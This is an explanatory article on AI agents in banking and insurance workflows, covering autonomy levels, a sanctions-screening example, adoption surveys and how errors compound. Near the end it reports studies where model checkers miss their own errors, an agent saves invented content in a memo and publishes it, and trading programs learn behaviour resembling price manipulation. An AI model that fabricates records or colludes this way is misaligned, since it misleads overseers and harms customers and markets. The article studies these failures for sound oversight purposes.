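# Agentic AI in financial workflows: oversight, attribution and accountability

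## What is an AI agent in a financial workflow, and how does it differ from an assistant?

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by choosing and carrying out a series of actions with software tools. Banks, brokers, insurers and corporate finance departments have begun to give agents everyday tasks, such as verifying a customer's identity, reconciling accounts or preparing a payment. Each of these is a workflow, a series of fixed or flexible steps that completes a task. Many employees of these firms also use AI assistants, which answer a request and leave any action to the person who asked. An agent, by contrast, changes records and moves cases forward itself, often before anyone has checked its work.

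This creates an oversight problem, because a person has to notice a wrong action in time to stop it. It also complicates attribution (establishing which person, model, tool or instruction caused an outcome) and accountability (the duty of a named person or firm to explain an outcome and bear its consequences). Financial firms had developed ways to handle these problems for human staff long before language models existed.

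The industry uses the word "agent" loosely. In *An agentic bank?*, a feature for the trade publication Risk.net, Alexander and Xiao (2026) advise treating claims of AI adoption sceptically, partly because nobody has a clear definition. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which brings together the UK's competition, financial, data protection and communications regulators, uses a broad definition. Its report *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) includes recommender systems and rule-based software if the service can take in data, make decisions and carry out actions. Banks are now buying the newer kind of agent, which is built on language models.

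### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers add ordinary software that feeds it data and carries out the instructions it returns. *Building effective agents*, a guide from Claude developer Anthropic, describes agents as typically just language models "using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop".

The loop starts when a person or another program gives the software a goal, such as "bring this customer's file up to date". The software sends the goal to the model with a list of the available tools and a description of each. The model writes a plan, or sometimes only a first step. It then writes a tool call, which is a single request to another program, for example to read a file or submit a payment. The request follows a set format and contains the name of the tool and the values to put into it, such as a company number.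 Software outside the model runs the request and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The model then produces either another tool call or a final answer.

The loop stops when the model signals that it has reached the goal, or when it meets an obstacle and hands the case to a person. It also stops at an approval gate, where the agent must wait for a person to accept or reject the next action. Developers commonly also limit the number of turns, so that an agent that is making no progress does not run indefinitely.

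During a run, the agent gets information about the outside world only through its tools. If a company registry lists a director who resigned last year, every later step builds on that error. Poor tool design can also cause mistakes. Anthropic's engineers found that their coding agent made mistakes with shortened file addresses once it had moved out of its starting folder. They changed the tool to require full addresses, and the mistakes stopped without any change to the model. A firm can also intervene during the loop, because the surrounding software executes each tool call and can refuse one.

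### Scripts, assistants, agents and groups of agents

Suppose the address in a bank's customer file differs from the address in the company registry. A fixed automated script compares the two fields and raises a flag. It does the same thing every time and cannot handle a situation its programmer did not foresee. An assistant can explain the likely reasons for the mismatch and draft a letter to the customer for an employee to read and send. An agent can search the registry's filing history, discover that the company moved in March, find the new lease among the bank's documents and correct the file.

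Several agents can also share the job, with one reading documents, another applying the bank's rules and another preparing the case for a reviewer. This requires orchestration software, which decides which agent or tool acts next and what information it receives. According to the DRCF, the insurer Allianz has seven specialised agents working together on a single claim for spoiled food.

A language model can also run inside a fixed script, and many products sold as agents probably work this way. The code sets the order of the steps, the model carries out each one, and programmed checks between them catch some errors. Anthropic recommends this for well-defined tasks because it is more predictable, and advises developers to add complexity only when a simpler design doesn't work well enough. Asaad (2026), in *Evolution of Financial AI*, makes a similar point about finance. A conventional statistical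 model trained on past repayments may beat a language model at scoring loan applicants, whereas a due-diligence review before an acquisition may need an agent because it has many connected steps.

The DRCF sorts AI services into five levels of autonomy:

1. A tool does what the user asks in the moment, such as summarising a document, without memory, initiative or outside actions.
2. An assistant plans a few steps, uses approved tools such as search, and proposes the next move, but leaves the user to carry it out.
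3. An operator handles a bounded workflow from start to finish once the user authorises it, copes with routine exceptions and reports back.
4. A collaborator starts and coordinates work without constant prompting, and needs human approval for high-impact decisions.
5. An autonomous actor makes decisions, manages resources and improves itself with little human help, perhaps under a budget limit and a kill switch.

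In March 2026, the DRCF said that most practical deployments were at the assistant and operator levels and that the two higher levels were still largely theoretical.

The DRCF uses "operator" differently from the paper it cites for its scale. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) names its five levels after the role left to the human user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Its "operator" is a person at the lowest level of agent autonomy, whereas the DRCF's is software that runs a whole workflow. A bank whose policy permits "operator-level" AI should state which scale it means.

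Feng and colleagues also argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. For example, Anthropic's *Agents for financial services* announces ten templates for financial work, and the same template can run beside an analyst on the desktop or by itself on a nightly schedule. Anthropic's descriptions of human involvement also vary. *Building AI agents in financial services* describes systems that handle long tasks "with minimal – if any – intervention", while the documentation for the templates, *Claude for Financial Services* (2026), states that "every output is staged for human sign-off". A buyer learns more from the list of tools an agent may call than from either description.

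### A periodic customer review, step by step

Know your customer (KYC) checks are those a financial firm must make on who its customers are and what risk they pose. Firms repeat these checks for as long as they keep the customer. GARP, the professional association for risk managers, reports that firms have traditionally done so at intervals of a quarter to a few years, with a shift towards reviews triggered by changes, such as in a company's ownership. In the United States, the bank examiners' manual, FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, calls for banks to update "on a risk basis" their customer information, including on beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control a company.

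Imagine a furniture importer that its bank rated low-risk three years ago. The bank now gives the whole review to one agent.

The agent first fetches the customer file. *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (2025) describes a KYC agent with twelve tools, one of which returns a customer's addresses, accounts, related parties, alerts and earlier sanctions hits in a single reply. In the importer's file, the agent finds a scanned shareholder register and extracts the names of the owners, two sisters who hold 60 and 40 per cent. It then queries the company registry, which shows that the 40 per cent stake now belongs to a foreign holding company. A script written for individual shareholders would stop here. The agent adds a step of its own, looks up the holding company and finds a sole owner who appears nowhere in the bank's file.

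Next, the agent screens all the names against sanctions lists and lists of politically exposed persons (people who hold prominent public positions). The screening service returns one possible match for the new owner, with the same surname, a similar first name and a birth year one year off. The agent has to compare full dates of birth, nationalities and addresses to determine whether the two are the same person.

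How much freedom the agent should have at this point is disputed. The rules file for Anthropic's KYC template, listed on skills.sh as *kyc-rules*, sends any sanctions hit to a person. BCG's *The Know Your Customer Agentic AI Revolution* proposes that the system "escalate only genuine high-risk cases", which saves far more labour but requires the software to judge which cases are genuine. Common names produce many false matches, so a bank that starts with the strict rule will feel pressure to relax it.

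If the agent concludes that these are two different people, it sets a risk rating using the bank's table of factors. In Anthropic's rules file, the factors include the jurisdiction, the type of customer, the number of ownership layers and how clearly the customer can explain the source of its funds. The importer has gained a foreign owner and an extra ownership layer, so its rating rises to medium. The agent records its reasons, updates the customer record, and either releases the account for normal use or restricts it until the importer sends more documents.

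| Step | Reads or writes | What it takes to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the file | Reads | Nothing |
| Extract the owners | Reads | Nothing, but later steps inherit any misreading |
| Query the company registry | Reads | Nothing |
| Screen the names | Reads, and may send names to an outside service | The bank cannot take back names it has sent |
| Resolve possible matches | Reads, then writes a decision to clear or escalate | Somebody must reopen a cleared match, and has little reason to look |
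| Set the risk rating | Writes a proposed value | Easy until it enters the record |
| Write the reasons | Writes a draft | Easy |
| Update the record | Writes | Possible if the old values survive, though other systems may have acted on the new ones |
| Release or restrict the account | Writes and takes effect outside the bank | Hard: money may have left, or the importer may have missed its payroll |

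The most important decision may be clearing the match, which happens several steps before the account changes. An approval gate in the obvious place, just before the change, would come after that decision.

Anthropic's own template mostly reads information rather than acting on it. *KYC Screener Cookbook*, a third-party guide in Thai, shows it as three subagents (a document reader, a rules engine and one that prepares escalations) whose file tools can only read and search. Anthropic's documentation adds that its agents do not post to a ledger or approve new customers. A bank can let the agent do more by connecting more tools, and may do so unintentionally. The twelve-tool agent described above can also run any query written in Cypher, a database language that can change records as well as read them. The database's permissions determine whether that tool is limited to reading.

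When an analyst does the same review with an assistant, the analyst opens the file, gives the assistant the shareholder register and gets back a table of owners to compare with the scan. The analyst sees the registry entry and may or may not notice the holding company. The possible match appears on the analyst's screen with both birth dates side by side. The assistant may suggest that these are different people and draft the reasons, but the analyst clears the match, enters the new rating and releases the account.

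With the agent, the analyst sees a finished case in a queue: a medium-risk importer, one cleared match, a four-sentence explanation, and the option to approve or reject. If the bank lets the agent close such cases alone, the analyst does not see them. The details are still in the execution trace, the time-stamped record of the agent's inputs, tool calls, outputs and approvals, but someone has to open the trace to see them.

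### Controls that firms already had

Financial firms design their controls expecting staff to make mistakes and occasionally steal. They also assume many other things about what staff are like.

Under the maker-checker rule, one person prepares a transaction and a different person approves it. The Central Bank of the UAE's *Internal Control Framework* calls this the "four-eyes" principle and lists double signatures and dual control of assets among its forms. The rule relies on two people judging independently, and on the maker working at human speed so that the checker has time to look properly. An agent can fill the checker's queue far faster than a person can. If the checker is a second copy of the same model, it may well misread the same document in the same way. A human checker may stop looking once the work seems reliably good. Ryan Hildebrand, chief innovation officer at Bankwell Bank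 in Connecticut, said in American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*: "I can see where verification doesn't happen like it should."

Separation of duties assigns functions such as payments, reconciliation and accounting to different people, so that nobody can both move money and hide the movement. It works because a fraud then needs accomplices, who are hard to recruit and afraid of being caught. An agent with access to the systems for all these functions recombines them, and the threat of dismissal does not deter it. Splitting the job among several agents restores the separation only if each has its own access rights.

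Authority limits cap what an employee may approve alone, such as the size of a loan. An older Basel Committee text on operational risk, reproduced by Better Regulation, ties approvals to "accountability to an appropriate level of management". A limit on each decision also limits the total loss, but only because a person can handle a limited number of cases a day. A clerk who may waive fees of up to £500 and handles 30 cases a day can give away £15,000 a day. An agent with the same limit and 3,000 cases a day can give away £1.5 million. However, a firm can programme a daily total into the payment system, which restricts an agent more firmly than a memo restricts a clerk.

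Financial institutions must keep records to do business. The Bank of Mauritius, in its guideline on accounting and internal control systems, does not regard an institution as prudent unless it keeps adequate records. Employees usually leave only a signature and a line or two of reasons, which has been tolerable because an investigator can question them. With an agent, investigators have to rely almost entirely on the record. That record can also be much fuller than an employee's, since software can log every tool call.

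The three lines of defence divide responsibility across the firm. The business units take risks and own them, the risk and compliance departments set rules and challenge the business units, and internal audit independently tests the work of both. Under guidelines published by the BIS, which hosts the global standard-setter for bank supervision, banks should apply this model "adequately and proportionally". The model rests on the assumption that business units understand how their own work gets done. A KYC team that has bought an agent from a supplier may understand the agent's results but know very little about how it reached them.

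CFA Institute's *AI Is Reshaping Bank Risk* (2026) warns that control frameworks designed before AI leave structural weaknesses when banks deploy AI widely. This is plausible for maker-checker controls and authority limits on single decisions, but less convincing for access rights and logging, which may be easier to impose on software than on people.

If the importer's new owner is in fact the man on the sanctions list, the match was cleared by mistake. An analyst who approved the case in a few seconds may have been supervising, or perhaps nobody was. Cao (2026), in *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions*, wants banks to establish who can intervene, and how far delegation goes, before they hand over the work.

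It may be unclear who or what caused the error. The model may have misread a birth date, the screening service may have held an incomplete entry, or the compliance department may have written a rule that let the agent clear matches in the first place. The DRCF calls this difficulty the "many hands problem". *The future of agentic AI*, Digital Watch's summary of the DRCF paper, names three of the parties involved: the company that provides the model, the company that builds a system around it and the firm that uses the system.

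The DRCF's position is that an agent's autonomy "does not diminish organisational responsibility for legal compliance", so a bank in the UK cannot blame the software for a decision the agent makes. This does not settle which person inside the bank has to explain the decision, or whether the supplier bears any of the loss.

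## Where do financial firms use agents, and how much do agents do without approval?

In recent surveys, more than half of respondents in finance say their firm is using or testing AI agents. Very few say an agent may take a critical action before a person has approved it. Agents in live use mostly prepare work for an employee, who then decides. For example, they correct payment records, draft replies to clients or gather evidence for cases. Some firms also let agents close low-risk cases on their own. Surveys define "agent" and "autonomy" differently, so it is hard to establish how many firms do this.

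### What the surveys asked

In October 2026 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms, published their fourth industry survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), from the finance desk of the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网财经), summarised the survey's results on agents, drawing on the Financial Times. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) covers firms around the world. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit that promotes secure computing, surveyed finance professionals for *The State of Cloud and AI for Financial Services 2026* (2026). American Banker surveyed banking leaders for SoundHound AI, which sells conversational AI, and EMARKETER reported the answers in *Banks need a plan for agentic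 AI*.

| Survey | Who answered | Using or testing agents | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England and FCA | About 100 regulated UK firms | 80% | Agents that firms say they have deployed |
| Cloud Security Alliance | 340 professionals worldwide | 62% | Capable agents and simple task bots alike |
| Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance | 352 fintechs and traditional firms | 52% | 29% piloting, 23% at a later stage |
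| American Banker, reported by EMARKETER | Banking leaders | 51% | 33% piloting, 18% "actively deploying" |

Journalists have often repeated the CSA's figures without the detail that explains them. CIO Dive reported that 62 per cent of financial firms had deployed agents, "with 93% of those firms giving the agents autonomy". Cybersecurity Dive wrote "some level of autonomy", which is closer. The CSA offered four levels, and the 93 per cent is everyone who did not choose the lowest:

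- No autonomy, where humans make all decisions: 7 per cent of those using agents.
- Limited autonomy, where the AI performs tasks under active human oversight: 55 per cent.
- Conditional autonomy, where the AI acts alone in low-risk situations within set limits: 33 per cent.
- High autonomy, where the AI acts independently even for critical actions: 5 per cent.

More than half of the 93 per cent therefore have agents that work under active supervision. Agents act alone only at the conditional and high levels, which together account for 38 per cent of agent users, or about 24 per cent of all respondents. The high level alone accounts for about 3 per cent of all respondents.

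The 62 per cent is a share of individual respondents, not of firms. The CSA recruited them partly through its own network, and some work for cloud providers or regulators. Another 11 per cent did not know whether their organisation used agents. According to the CSA's announcement, *Financial Services Industry Shifts from AI Adoption to Governance* (2026), Anjuna commissioned the survey. Anjuna sells software for controlling agents, so it benefits if banks believe that agents are already widely used.

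In the UK survey, 2 per cent of firms, or about two, gave their agents a high degree of autonomy. Fewer than a tenth expected agents to execute trades within the next year. People at the other firms don't necessarily approve every action, since an agent that clears routine sanctions matches by itself, like the one in the furniture importer's review, might well count as having only moderate autonomy.

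Much of the spread between these surveys probably comes from who answered and whether pilots were counted. Cambridge and American Banker both separated pilots from wider use, and both found that only about a fifth of respondents had gone beyond a pilot. Firm size matters too. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites a survey from early 2025 in which 21 per cent of finance and real estate firms had adopted AI of any kind, while the Bank of England and the FCA had found about 75 per cent in 2024. Across the UK economy, larger firms adopt AI at more than twice the rate of smaller ones, and the regulators' sample probably leans towards larger firms.

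*UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that the regulators' figure for firms using any kind of AI had reached 86 per cent by 2026. If 80 per cent of firms say they have agents, that is nearly every firm that uses AI. Agents have probably spread very fast, and many firms probably also use the word for tools they would have called chatbots two years ago.

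### Payments, accounting and customer checks

Among the CSA's agent users, 63 per cent have agents in customer service, 44 per cent in back-office work and 41 per cent in fraud detection or anti-money-laundering monitoring. Only 22 per cent use them in credit underwriting and 20 per cent in trading or investment management. In *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of financial regulators internationally, describes a similar pattern for AI in general, with banks moving quickly in operations and risk management and more cautiously where front-office staff make core financial decisions.

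One of the most detailed public accounts of a live system covers payments at BNY, a New York bank that holds assets and moves money for other institutions. BNY calls its larger systems "digital employees". Each is a bundle of agents with its own login and email address, according to the bank's chief executive in Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025). By February 2026 the bank had 134 of them and about 48,100 human staff, according to InvestmentNews' *BNY, Goldman double down on tech with 'digital employees' and AI agents* (2026).

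One of BNY's digital employees repairs cross-border payments that have a missing or wrong country code. The bank had tried scripted bots for this, but they needed so much maintenance that staff were in effect doing two jobs. The agent reads the address and queries a mapping service to work out, for example, whether "York" is in the United Kingdom, South Africa or Western Australia. It then checks the country code and submits the corrected payment to a person for review. Another handles clients' questions about their payments. It judges how urgent a message is, collects records from several systems and drafts an answer, which a manager reviews.

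These descriptions come from *The Making of a Frontier Firm* by Microsoft, which supplies part of the platform that BNY's agents run on. Microsoft reports that payment checks which took five or six minutes now take under 30 seconds, and that open payment investigations fell by nearly 80 per cent. It gives no error rate and no dates for the fall in investigations. Microsoft also says that reviewers sent back some of the payment agent's work out of old habit, when nothing was wrong with it. That may be true, but without counts readers cannot tell habit from justified caution.

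In *AI In the Next Phase*, BNY lists payment processing, client onboarding and reconciliation among the uses of AI it had in production by late 2025. Some of these may be simpler tools than agents.

Goldman Sachs was at an earlier stage when it presented its plans for trade accounting and client onboarding. Its agents run on Anthropic's Claude, and American Banker's *Goldman equips AI agents to do trade accounting, onboarding* describes them as working alongside rules-based systems and human oversight. They are meant for workflows with so many exceptions that a fixed script would keep stopping. "Human oversight" could mean signing off on every entry or checking a small sample at the end of the month, which would give the agents very different amounts of freedom. According to AI News' *Goldman Sachs tests autonomous AI agents for process-heavy work*, tests suggested time savings in onboarding,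 reconciliation and document review, but the bank had not shared specific performance figures.

As of mid-2026, HSBC had only announced its largest agent project in financial crime. In June, HSBC (2026) said it would work with Google Cloud on a system to detect risk earlier among the nearly one billion transactions it monitors each month. The bank expects to intervene twice as fast once it has found a risk. It promises to keep human judgement "at the centre", but doesn't specify which steps an agent may complete alone, such as closing an alert or blocking a payment. The tool HSBC describes as already in use is an assistant, which has cut the time thousands of employees spend preparing for client meetings from hours to minutes. HSBC also announced a centre in Singapore to develop agents for corporate treasury work.

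The FSB says that financial institutions have reported faster and more accurate KYC checks with AI, but it does not distinguish agents from older systems.

### Claims, customer service and trading

Insurers increasingly use AI to handle claims, according to the FSB, although adoption varies by country. Allianz, for example, uses seven agents for one narrow type of claim, spoiled food. These claims are small, common and easy to check against records of power cuts, so an insurer risks little by automating most of the work.

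The CSA's customer service category includes chatbots that answer enquiries, many of which would be assistants under the definition used here. Agents that change something on a customer's behalf are newer. In December 2025, Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* described several at British banks, none yet in general use by customers. NatWest was testing a system that investigates and analyses complaints. Lloyds had started piloting a money-management tool among its own employees, and Starling was preparing a tool that would set up standing orders and spending limits.

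In Spain, BBVA's Financial Coach was setting money aside for customers on its own by mid-2025, according to Mousavizadeh and Ayles (2025) in *Why agentic is so hard*. They describe the tool as in its infancy, and the results BBVA cited came from its other financial health tools. Moving money into a customer's own savings pot is much easier to reverse than a payment to a stranger.

In trading, agents support people who make the decisions. JPMorgan's Ask David is in effect an assistant for financial advisers, answering questions they would otherwise send to the investment research team. A supervising agent plans the response and calls three others, which query databases, search the firm's documents and run analytics. When the system has low confidence in any part of a response, it consults a human specialist. Mousavizadeh and Ayles report that advisers now get answers in seconds, but give no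 figures for accuracy.

JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not allow AI to decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网财经. The CSA's figure of 20 per cent for trading and investment management is consistent with this, because it includes algorithmic trading, which firms used long before language models. One reason for caution is that several programs could together cause harm even if each works as intended. In a simulation at the Wharton School, trading programs that did not communicate still learned to respond to each other in ways that could amount to price manipulation.

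### How much of the adoption is real?

Alexander and Xiao argue in Risk.net that adoption claims are hard to trust, both because a definition is missing and because firms have no good way to measure the return.

The number of agents an institution reports depends heavily on what it counts as an agent. The Bank of England has 2,000 agents for 5,800 employees and expects to have 5,000, its chief technology officer said in Technology Record's *Agentic AI marks new operational phase for financial services*. At BNY, more than one in three employees has built a custom agent, for example to summarise risk reports, according to Forrester's *BNY Built Its Digital Workforce Backward*. With about 48,000 staff, that comes to some 16,000 agents, so BNY could truthfully report either 134 agents or 16,000.

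Claims about agents also tend to become exaggerated as people repeat them. Forrester calls BNY's payment validation agents "real autonomous agents", although by Microsoft's account the payment agent submits its corrections to a person. CIO Dive reports that BNY has "hundreds" of digital employees. The CSA writes that Goldman Sachs "deployed" autonomous software engineers across its 12,000 developers, but the headline of the CNBC article it cites calls the project a pilot. PYMNTS's *AWS and Microsoft Present Agentic AI's Banking Business Case* reports that Amazon's cloud business, which sells tools for building agents, warns customers about "agent washing", or presenting basic automation as agentic AI. In Global Finance's *AI In Finance*, Armand Angeli, who works on AI for the French network of finance directors, argues that very few true uses of agentic AI exist.

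The evidence on returns is also weak. In the Cambridge survey, 55 per cent of all firms and 76 per cent of large institutions found it difficult to measure the value of their AI. Forty per cent reported higher profits from AI and 43 per cent reported no change, but these answers cover every kind of AI, not only agents. More than half of the firms spent under $100,000 a year on AI, yet they reported high maturity in generative and agentic AI. The Cambridge researchers suggest that ready-made products have made agents cheap to adopt, but firms spending so little may have bought only a few subscriptions.

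On the other side, techUK, the trade body for the British technology industry, documents live deployments in fraud, customer operations, capital markets, insurance and payments in *Agents of Change* (2026). Its members sell many of these systems, but deployments in daily use are hard to dismiss as a matter of definition. The FCA-commissioned *The Mills Review* also describes firms moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them. BNY's payment agent is good evidence from a live deployment, because it has one narrow task and the bank can compare how long that task took before and after the agent was introduced.

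Angeli's "very few" looks too strong in late 2026, though the sceptics are right that the headline percentages are weak evidence of autonomy. In June 2025, Mousavizadeh and Ayles wrote that banks were "overpromising and underdelivering" on agents. Executives told them that agents were hard to monitor on complex tasks and hard to connect to old mainframes, and that risk teams were already struggling to keep AI away from sensitive data. Banks have since put more agents into daily work, mostly by keeping the tasks narrow and having a person at the end of the process.

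Firms may not always know how much freedom their software has. In the UK survey, outside suppliers provided 53 per cent of the AI systems that firms considered most important. Only 24 per cent of firms said they understood such systems in depth, and 81 per cent relied mainly on the supplier's assurances about safety. Counts of how many cases agents closed without a person, and how many of those staff later had to reopen, would be more informative than another survey. BNY's managers already have a dashboard that tracks volumes, missed transactions and approval outcomes, so at least one bank could publish similar figures.

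## How do errors build up over many steps?

An agent that gets 99 per cent of its steps right will finish only about 60 per cent of 50-step cases without a mistake, if every mistake counts and nobody repairs any. Real agents can do better or worse than this. They repair some of their errors, and others do no harm, but they also make errors that a second agent will probably miss too.

### The basic calculation

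Suppose a workflow has n steps, the agent gets each one right with probability p, and a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another. Each step multiplies the chance that the whole case is right by p, so after n steps that chance is p^n. With p = 0.99 and n = 50, it is 0.605. If a bank put 10,000 customer files through such an agent, about 3,950 would contain at least one mistake.

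A check after each step that catches and repairs a share c of the errors lowers the error rate per step from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − c). With c = 0.9, that is 0.001. The chance that the whole case is right rises to 0.999^50, or about 0.951, and the bank has about 490 wrong files.

With p at 0.99 throughout, the number of wrong files per 10,000 depends on the length of the workflow and the quality of the check:

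| Share of errors repaired | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 956 | 3,950 | 8,660 |
| 50% | 489 | 2,217 | 6,330 |
| 90% | 100 | 488 | 1,814 |
| 99% | 10 | 50 | 198 |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to give the number of steps an agent can take before its success rate falls to s, which is ln(s)/ln(p). At p = 0.99, success falls to 50 per cent after 69 steps, and at p = 0.999 after 693, so a small gain in accuracy per step allows a much longer task. But a bank that wants 99 per cent of its files right, with 50 steps per file, needs an agent that makes only about one error in 5,000 steps.

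The formula can also use success rates measured in live systems. In a clinical pilot that *GraphFlow* (2026) describes, 97.08 per cent of attempts to create an order in the patient record system succeeded. At that rate, a workflow that needed five such calls would succeed in about 86 per cent of cases, and one that needed ten would succeed in about 74 per cent. *GraphFlow* treats these figures as an illustration, because one outage can cause many failures at once, while retries and staff rescue other cases.

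### Does the error rate stay the same?

The formula uses the same p for step 50 as for step 1. Sinha and colleagues tested this assumption with a task that needs no planning, in which a model looks up numbers in a list and keeps a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50 per cent accuracy within 15 turns, and accuracy on each single turn also declined as the task went on. The researchers then planted wrong answers in the record of the model's earlier turns. The more they planted, the more new mistakes the model made. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect. Leading models now reason in this way, so the problem is probably smaller than it was in 2025.

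For longer tasks, much of the debate rests on data from METR, a research organisation that compares agents' success rates with the time people need for the same task. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an agent's risk of failure is constant for each minute a person would need for the task. He withdrew this hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after a new analysis by Gus Hamilton suggested that the risk falls during a task. Ord also warned that two curves that fit the data about equally well differ by a factor of 20 on how long a task agents can complete with 99 per cent reliability. Banks need to know what agents can do at that level of reliability, and METR's headline figure, which is for 50 per cent, is a poor guide to this.

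*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) showed that such curves cannot determine whether the risk rises or falls within a task. Harder tasks fail early and leave mostly easy ones, so the failure rate appears to fall even if the risk within every task is rising.

Zhao gave models the same chain of sums at two lengths. In the first experiment, the model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. In a later experiment, the failure rate on steps 19 to 24 was 1.8 per cent in the short task and 13.4 per cent in the long one. Much of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the instructions. When Zhao set the second half as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate value, the error rate fell back to about that of the short task.

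These were two open models doing arithmetic, which is very different from a bank's workflow. Still, a bank could split a customer review in the same way, by verifying the list of owners and then starting the name screening as a new task. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) went further, splitting a very long task into the smallest possible steps and correcting errors along the way. It assumed the steps were already defined, and a bank can define them more easily for a reconciliation than for an investigation.

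Document editing gives another test of the formula. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, asked models to make an edit and then reverse it, and compared the result with the original. One of the documents was a charity's accounting ledger, which the model had to split by expense category and merge again. After one pair of edits, GPT 5.4 scored 94.3 per cent for preserving the documents. At a constant rate of loss, the score would fall to 56 per cent after ten pairs and 5 per cent after fifty, but the measured scores were 71.5 and 58.7 per cent.

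So the formula was much too pessimistic for long chains, though part of the slowdown may be Zhao's sorting effect again, with easy documents surviving intact. The losses were also less steady than the averages suggest. Most rounds went almost perfectly, and then a single round lowered the score by 10 to 30 points or more. Such failures accounted for about 80 per cent of the total loss. The models tested dated from early 2026 or before, and newer ones would probably do better. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law", and describes outcomes as either fine or catastrophically derailed.

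### Repairs, harmless mistakes and shared causes

Agents notice some of their own mistakes, but fixing one doesn't always lead to a correct result. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) examined tasks in which agents made at least one error while building financial models in spreadsheets. MiniMax M2.5 fixed an error in 47 per cent of these tasks but finished only 9 per cent correctly. Claude Opus 4.6 fixed an error in 50 per cent and finished 45 per cent correctly, so a firm that only counted repairs would rate the two about equally.

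Some steps also leave the outcome unchanged. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested agents on 50 tasks in two simulated banks. In a trial run, an agent that should have given a customer one credit of $204 posted two, of $121 and $83, but the customer still received the right amount. In the formula, n should count only the steps that can spoil the result. If a 50-step review has 15 such steps, the unchecked agent produces about 1,400 wrong files per 10,000 instead of 3,950.

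A firm can tell little about how many files will be wrong from the accuracy of single steps unless it also knows how the errors are distributed. With 10,000 files, 50 steps per file and a 1 per cent error rate at each step, only 100 files are wrong if the errors all fall in the same files, perhaps because the scans are unreadable. If no file contains more than one error, 5,000 are wrong. However, when an agent and its checker make the same errors, more files end up wrong because the checker misses the agent's mistakes.

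### Why a second copy of the model is a weak check

In theory, adding a second check that is fully independent and as good as the 90 per cent check would cut the number of wrong files from about 490 to 50. If the second check misses exactly the same errors as the first, the number stays at about 490.

Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, works out the cases in between. Suppose a check misses 30 per cent of errors on average. If every error has the same 30 per cent chance of being missed, two checks miss 9 per cent. But if the model always misses the same 30 per cent of errors and always catches the rest, adding more checks doesn't reduce the share missed. Each round removes the easy errors and leaves the ones the checker is worst at finding. In Han's worked example, half of the answers are wrong at the start and the checks are moderately correlated. After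 five checks, 95.3 per cent of the accepted answers are right, compared with 99.8 per cent if the checks were independent.

Evidence suggests that models share many blind spots with their own copies. Han cites a test in which 14 open models missed 64.5 per cent of their own errors when checking their work, but caught the same errors when someone else presented them. With a check that weak, the 50-step agent would produce about 2,760 wrong files instead of 490. Hiding who wrote the answer does not solve the problem. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models on wrong answers to questions about medical images, using a fresh session that did not show where the answers came from. The odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when it had produced that answer itself.

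Buying the checker from another supplier gives only limited protection, because models from different suppliers often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. The overlap was larger between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend. Using a different type of automated judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built specially for grading and found that the two kinds tended to make the same errors.

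In an example from Rupawalla's simulated banks, a customer was due credits for two returns, less processing fees. In 27 of 32 attempts, models from four developers deducted the fees from the credits and then charged them again. A second model that reads the same documents might well approve the double charge. A few lines of ordinary code that add up all the fees charged to the account would catch it. This fits Han's advice to change the checker's source of evidence before adding more checks.

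### Errors that stop the work and errors that pass

If an agent enters an account number with a digit missing, the payment system rejects it, and someone loses time but no money moves. If the agent enters a valid number that belongs to another customer, the workflow continues with the mistake in the record.

Later steps build on an earlier error. If the agent in the furniture importer's review had overlooked the foreign holding company, it would have screened the wrong names, perhaps flawlessly, and written a sensible explanation for a low risk rating. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes such results as internally consistent yet fundamentally wrong. In one *SaaS-Bench* (2026) task, an agent setting up a client in accounting software confused an individual customer with a company. Two invoices, a payment and a journal entry depended on that customer record.

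An error may surface long after the agent could easily have fixed it. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) describes a run in which an agent had to list the most expensive recurring charges in a simulated bank account. The agent went wrong at step 14, but the failure became identifiable only at step 64. By then the agent had saved invented content in a memo and published it, and the original screen was no longer among the 20 screenshots it could see.

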